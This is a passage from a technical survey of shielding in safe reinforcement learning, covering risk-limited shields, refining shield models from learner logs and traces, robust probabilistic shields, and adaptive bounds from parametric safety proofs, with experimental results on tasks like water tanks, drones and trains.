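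Suppose chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. In each room it can choose a harmless action or one that leads to disaster, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 0.5. The agent may therefore take the dangerous action in one room but not in both. A shield observes only the agent's current room, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it permits a policy with a risk of 1. If it forbids the action in either room, it blocks a policy that stays within the limit. Heck and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no shield, however much computation it uses, can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that respects it.

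The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the other room. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but it can let the risk exceed the limit. The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible there. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it permitted only the actions that a classical shield permits.

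Heck and colleagues therefore also build shields step by step from recorded behaviour, adding a risky choice only if the total risk stays within the limit. They tested this on a drone-delivery task with a risk limit of 0.2 and an agent that ignored safety. Their shield allowed 66 per cent of the agent's actions, compared with 21 per cent for the classical shield. An older heuristic shield allowed every action, and the risk rose to 0.24, above the limit.

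Unlike blocking shields, these shields cannot safely change during a run. The union of two blocking shields is always safe, but the union of two shields that each use up the risk budget can exceed it. For example, a shield that updated itself at every step could approve the dangerous action in each of the two rooms when the agent was there. Each update would look acceptable on its own, but the agent would meet disaster in every run. Heck and colleagues therefore update the shield only between runs.

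### Choosing a policy

If a violation would destroy equipment or hurt someone, only policies that are proven safe are acceptable: blocking, a backup controller, or a run-time search that counts unfinished lines of play as lost. The designer then has to consider that these policies may keep the learner from finishing its task. For example, a learner confined to positions 0 and 1 of the slide is safe but can never finish a task at position 3.

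This calculation changes when the controller has a safe idle action. Where it can stay put without risk, as at positions 0 to 3, a program can hold the learner at the edge of M while computing the next verdict, and the only drawback is the delay. A parked robot has such an action, but a car in moving traffic generally does not, and neither does the boiler. In those cases, the verdict has to arrive before the next decision, or a backup controller has to act in the meantime.

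One shield can use different policies in different states:

1. If some action is sure to keep the play in M or in the backup's region R, permit every such action.
2. If the learner wants an action outside that list and the system can idle safely, hold it and search from the states that the action could lead to.
3. If the play is outside both regions, permit only actions not proved losing, prefer those that could lead back into M or R, and alert an operator.

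The third rule offers no guarantee, but a play that starts in M or R never needs it as long as the real environment stays within the model.

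## Refining a shield's model with a learner's experience

A running shield can log where each action led and which actions the learner would have taken if the shield had allowed them. A program can use both kinds of data to refine the shield's model. How much it can refine the model depends on whether the designer already knows the rules of the concrete game, because experience can prove only some of the facts that a shield needs.

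### What an observed move proves

Suppose the learner chooses "off" at level 1 of the water tank and the tank runs dry. This observation proves that "off" can be fatal at level 1, which confirms one step of a counterstrategy. To confirm a whole counterstrategy, the program must have observed a harmful reply to every action available in that state. If a reply leads to a state that is still safe, the program needs the same evidence for that state. In a finite game, a finite log can contain all this evidence, so experience can prove that a state is losing.

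A log of the learner's experience cannot prove that a state is winning, because the proof requires an action to which every possible reply is harmless, and the log contains only the replies that happened. If the learner has chosen "off" at level 2 ten thousand times and the tank has never lost more than one unit, a loss of two units may still be possible. Observed moves alone therefore never add a state to M, the set of states proved winning.

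A learner's observations can remove actions that the shield used to allow. If the tank loses two units in a round, which the model ruled out, the program has to add that move to the model and solve the game again. Levels 1 to 9 are all still winning, but "off" is now unsafe at level 2. A shield computed once is not corrected in this way. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the controller wins as soon as the environment departs from the model.

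We learn more from repeated observations if the environment moves at random with fixed probabilities. But Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even then, no number of samples proves that a move is absent. After ten thousand rounds without a loss of two units, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of such a loss still extends up to 0.037 per cent.

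Closing this gap requires an assumption. The designer may know which moves are possible but not how likely they are, or may know a minimum probability for every possible move, say 1 per cent. With such a minimum, the program adds up the lower confidence bounds for the moves it has seen from a state under a given action. If the sum exceeds 99 per cent, less than 1 per cent remains, which is too little for an unseen move. This calculation doesn't work against a hostile environment, which has no fixed probabilities and can hold back a move until it does harm.

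### Choosing splits in a known game

If the designer knows the concrete game, the program can check any action exactly and needs experience only to decide which block to split first. In the tank with the blocks 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, a list of actions per block permits 12 of the 15 safe pairs. The table shows the other three, with invented counts of how often the learner selected each.

| Blocked request | Times requested | Possible next levels |
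|---|---|---|
| "off" at 2 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| "off" at 3 | 5 | 2, 3 |
| "on" at 7 | 0 | 8, 9 |

The log also contains requests that the shield correctly blocked, such as "off" at level 1. The program checks every logged request against the tank's rules and drops those that could leave M. The remaining 45 requests all come from the low block, so the program applies the earlier splitting rule only to that block. The split produces {1} and {2, 3} and restores two of the three lost pairs. Splitting the high block would restore one pair that the learner has never requested.

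The counts affect only the order of the splits. The concrete rules determine where each split falls and what each new block permits, so a misleading log can waste computing time but cannot make the shield unsafe.

Logs of blocked requests can be misleading. When the shield is placed before the learner, no requests are blocked, so the program would have to run the learner's choice rule on the full list of actions and log the result without carrying it out. A learner that is penalized for each blocked request may stop making requests that would have been useful. A count of zero at level 7 may only mean that the learner has not reached that level yet.

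Requests can also guide the program to states outside M. On the slide, when only positions 0 and 1 are proved winning, a learner at 1 that repeatedly requests to advance guides the program to position 2. The learner cannot request any action at position 3 until the shield lets it get there. Refinement by request therefore spreads outwards from the learner's position, unlike refinement by the border rule.

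Heck and colleagues' experiments with risk-limited shields give some evidence of how much the learner's behaviour matters. In the drone task from the previous section, the shield built from recorded runs allowed far more of the reward-seeking agent's actions than the classical shield did. A shield that started without recordings and updated itself between runs allowed somewhat fewer, 54 per cent. All three shields allowed 72 per cent of a random agent's actions. Random requests probably spread the risk budget too thinly, and a limited number of splits could run out in the same way.

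### Early results on learning the model from traces

Without the rules of the concrete game, the program has to build the abstract model itself. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, do this while the learner trains. Their program records what the controller and the environment did in each round and whether the result was acceptable. It then works in the opposite direction from refinement:

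1. It arranges all recorded histories in a tree, with a separate state for each history.
2. It merges two states if nothing recorded after one contradicts what it recorded after the other.
3. It solves the safety game on the merged model and installs the resulting shield.
4. It repeats this as new data arrive.

Merging lets the shield block an action after a history where the learner has never tried it. Suppose two histories both leave the tank at level 9, and the learner has tried "on" after only one of them, causing an overflow. If the program has merged the states these histories reach, the shield also blocks "on" after the other history.

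With little data, almost nothing contradicts a merge, so the standard algorithm merges states that differ and the shield blocks harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if they share a recorded continuation longer than some threshold. The threshold is high while training runs are short, so the algorithm usually merges more readily as training goes on.

Under the allowing policy from the previous section, an action that the program has never observed in a state counts as safe. The shield still blocks an action if any recorded reply to it leads to a violation, even if other replies were harmless.

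Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, from a water tank to a racing game with images as input, and trained each learner 30 times. In every task, the shielded learners had the fewest training runs with violations on average. Shielding reduced these runs by about 77 per cent in the racing game but by only 20 per cent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid shared with another robot. The table compares the best controllers after training on four of the tasks. The last two columns give the share of test runs without a violation.

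| Task | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield | Safe runs, no shield | Safe runs, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −147.61 | −92.93 | 57% | 100% |
| Racing car | 375.53 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% |
| Robot on a sidewalk | 0.93 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% |
| Grid with two robots | 0.37 | 0.07 | 80% | 73% |

The shielded learners earned the highest reward in five of the seven tasks. In the other two, shown in the last rows of the table, wrong merges probably blocked useful exploration.

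Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned model contains all the behaviour of the real system. The program cannot check this condition, but it holds in the limit if the learner eventually tries every permitted action and its runs are long enough to reach every state. The proof also requires that the two players' actions fully determine the outcome. The experiments meet this requirement because Waga and colleagues removed all other randomness from the tasks. The method blocks only what resembles a recorded violation, so violations during learning are expected.

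Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, allow random outcomes. Their program also merges states in a tree of histories, but it merges two states when a statistical test finds no significant difference between their futures. It turns the recorded frequencies into probabilities. The designer supplies a function that reduces each state to what matters for safety. In their gridworlds this is the type of ground and which neighbouring tiles are pits.

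After every 1,000 training runs, the program learns a new model and builds a new shield. The shield blocks an action if its probability of avoiding a pit for two steps is below 95 per cent of the safest action's.

During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that an unseen action leaves the state unchanged, so the learner can explore. For the final shield, they propose a model in which every unseen action leads to a violation. This amounts to switching from the allowing policy to the blocking policy after exploration.

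They ran 24 slippery gridworlds, in three shapes and eight sizes, with 30 repetitions of 30,000 training runs each:

- **Zigzag**, where the path to the goal runs close to pits. Shielding made no difference on the three smallest grids. On the fourth, shielded learners began to reach the goal after about 7,000 runs, and unshielded ones needed about twice as long. On the two largest, unshielded learners never reached it consistently.
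- **Shortcuts**, where good paths lie further from the pits. Rewards and violations were almost the same with and without a shield at every size.
- **Walls**, where walls and pits block the shortest path. Again the three smallest grids showed no difference. On the largest, shielded learners reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 runs, and unshielded ones did not manage it in 30,000.

In the walls grids, shielding helped only where the learned model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. On the three smallest grids the model was slightly larger than the grid, so the learner gained no useful generalization from it. In the zigzag grids, the results varied more between repetitions when a shield was used, and in the largest grid the number of violations still varied widely at the end of training.

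The method offers no absolute guarantee of safety. Tappler and colleagues state that the learner has to experience some violations before the program can learn what causes them. The first shield permits every action, and the learners consistently fell into pits at the start of training on the zigzag grids.

### Known moves, uncertain probabilities

Later work assumes more about the system to get stronger guarantees. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer knows the MDP's graph but not its probabilities. The program estimates the probabilities by counting how often each move occurs while the learner trains, and periodically computes a new shield from these estimates.

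The simplest estimate gives each move a single probability, adjusted so that unseen moves get more than zero. For example, if an action has two possible outcomes and the first occurred in all eight trials, one possible adjustment gives estimates of 90 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second. A more careful estimate gives each move an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence.

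Suppose a model gives an interval of 10 to 30 per cent for the probability that an action leads to disaster, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield assumes 30 per cent and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10 per cent and permits it. More data on the action would show whether its probability exceeds the limit, but the learner can't collect that data if a robust shield blocks the action. An optimistic shield lets the learner collect it, but the risk sometimes exceeds the limit.

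Even when the estimates are right, the guarantee is limited because the shield looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores risks the learner has already taken. The learner can reach a state where every action exceeds the limit, and the shield then permits the actions closest to the safest one. Violations can occur during learning under either kind of shield.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues separate data collection from learning. Before training, their program samples every action in every state of a simulator and computes an interval for each transition probability. It then solves a game in which the controller picks actions and an adversary picks probabilities within the intervals. The resulting shield keeps the total probability of a violation below a chosen limit in the true system, provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities. The designer sets the confidence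 level for that condition, which was 95 per cent in the experiments.

The shield is also guaranteed to leave available, up to a small loss of reward, every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. As samples accumulate and the intervals shrink, the shield approaches the least restrictive one for the true system. If the shield works on merged states, this guarantee also requires that a sequence of blocks and actions always determine the sequence of real states behind it.

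This does not contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can both guarantee a risk limit and allow every policy that respects it, because the shield here observes something different. It observes how the learner divides its risk budget among the possible next states, which the learner must do before chance picks one. In the example with two equally likely rooms and a limit of 0.5, the learner can assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the plan, permits the dangerous action in the first room and blocks it in the second.

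The experiments cover two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and a Pacman game, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. With too few samples, the program sometimes could not build a shield because no policy met the safety limit for every probability in the intervals. The robust shields it did build met the limit in every setting, and their rewards rose with the number of samples towards those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Shields built from single-number estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate.

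Each measured safety level comes from only 15 test runs, averaged over three training runs. That is too few to confirm a small risk, so the evidence for safety is mainly the theorem. The learner can still cause violations during training, but their total probability is below p. The sampling phase tries every action everywhere, including the dangerous ones, so it is harmless only because it happens in a simulator.

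### Bounds that tighten during the run

One observation can be enough for a shield to permit an action it had forbidden, if the designer knows a law that relates one round to the others. Suppose the tank loses the same amount in every round, and the designer knows only that this amount is 0, 1 or 2. At first the shield has to forbid "off" at level 2. After one round with a loss of 1, it can always permit the action there.

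*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to shields for systems governed by differential equations. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities and a controller whose rules depend on bounds on those quantities. Before the system runs, the expert proves that the controller is safe whenever the bounds are correct. At run time, measurements tighten the bounds.

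Their basic example is a train that must stop before a given point. If the driver requests an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. Bounds on θ and φ give a braking rate b that the train is certain to achieve, so it can stop from speed v within a distance of v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, this distance is 400 metres if b is 0.5 m/s². If measurements raise b to 0.8 m/s², the distance falls to 250 metres, so the train can keep its speed for about 150 metres longer.

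The expert has to prove several facts, with a proof assistant where automatic methods fail:

- The controller's rules keep the train in states from which it can still stop.
- Some permitted action always exists.
- Tighter bounds never turn a state that counted as safe into an unsafe one.
- Every rule that derives a bound from measurements is correct.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The program subtracts this probability from a fixed safety budget and stops changing the bounds when the budget runs out. Averaging several measurements gives a tighter bound with the same probability of error. The program must choose which measurements to average without using their values, because picking the most favourable ones would invalidate the calculation.

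Feng and colleagues prove that the system stays safe forever, even while learning, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget. The proof assumes that the real system fits the form of the model, the noise has the stated distribution, and the system starts in a state already proven safe under the first bounds.

In the experiments, the budget was 10⁻³ for a train on one fixed track, and 10⁻⁷ per training run when the surroundings changed between runs. No shielded learner crashed during training or testing. The table gives the reward after training for a shield with fixed bounds and for one that adapts.

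| Task | No shield | Fixed bounds | Adaptive bounds | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

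Adaptation recovered most of the reward that the fixed shield lost, and nearly all of it in the last two tasks. The robot never learned to cross the river with fixed bounds, but with adaptive bounds it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

### From blocked requests to checked splits

A complete loop would log the requests the shield rejects, find the blocks responsible, split them, check the new blocks against the concrete game and install the new shield. The tank example covers all these steps for a known game, using techniques from earlier sections.

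None of the methods described here connects all the steps. Waga and colleagues and Tappler and colleagues rebuild a model from traces, but have no concrete rules to check it against. The two methods for uncertain probabilities narrow intervals on a fixed set of states. Feng and colleagues come closest to refinement on request. In some of their tasks, the learner also learns when to use the safety budget, so it improves the bounds where this raises its reward. But the bounds are part of a model written by an expert, and the method does not split blocks.

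Heck and colleagues cite one approach that uses a learner's experience to drive abstraction refinement, adapting a shield's model to what the agent observes. They add that such approaches can provide provable safety only with formal guarantees on the model's accuracy. When the designer knows the concrete game, its rules provide that guarantee, and the learner's requests only have to determine the order of refinement.
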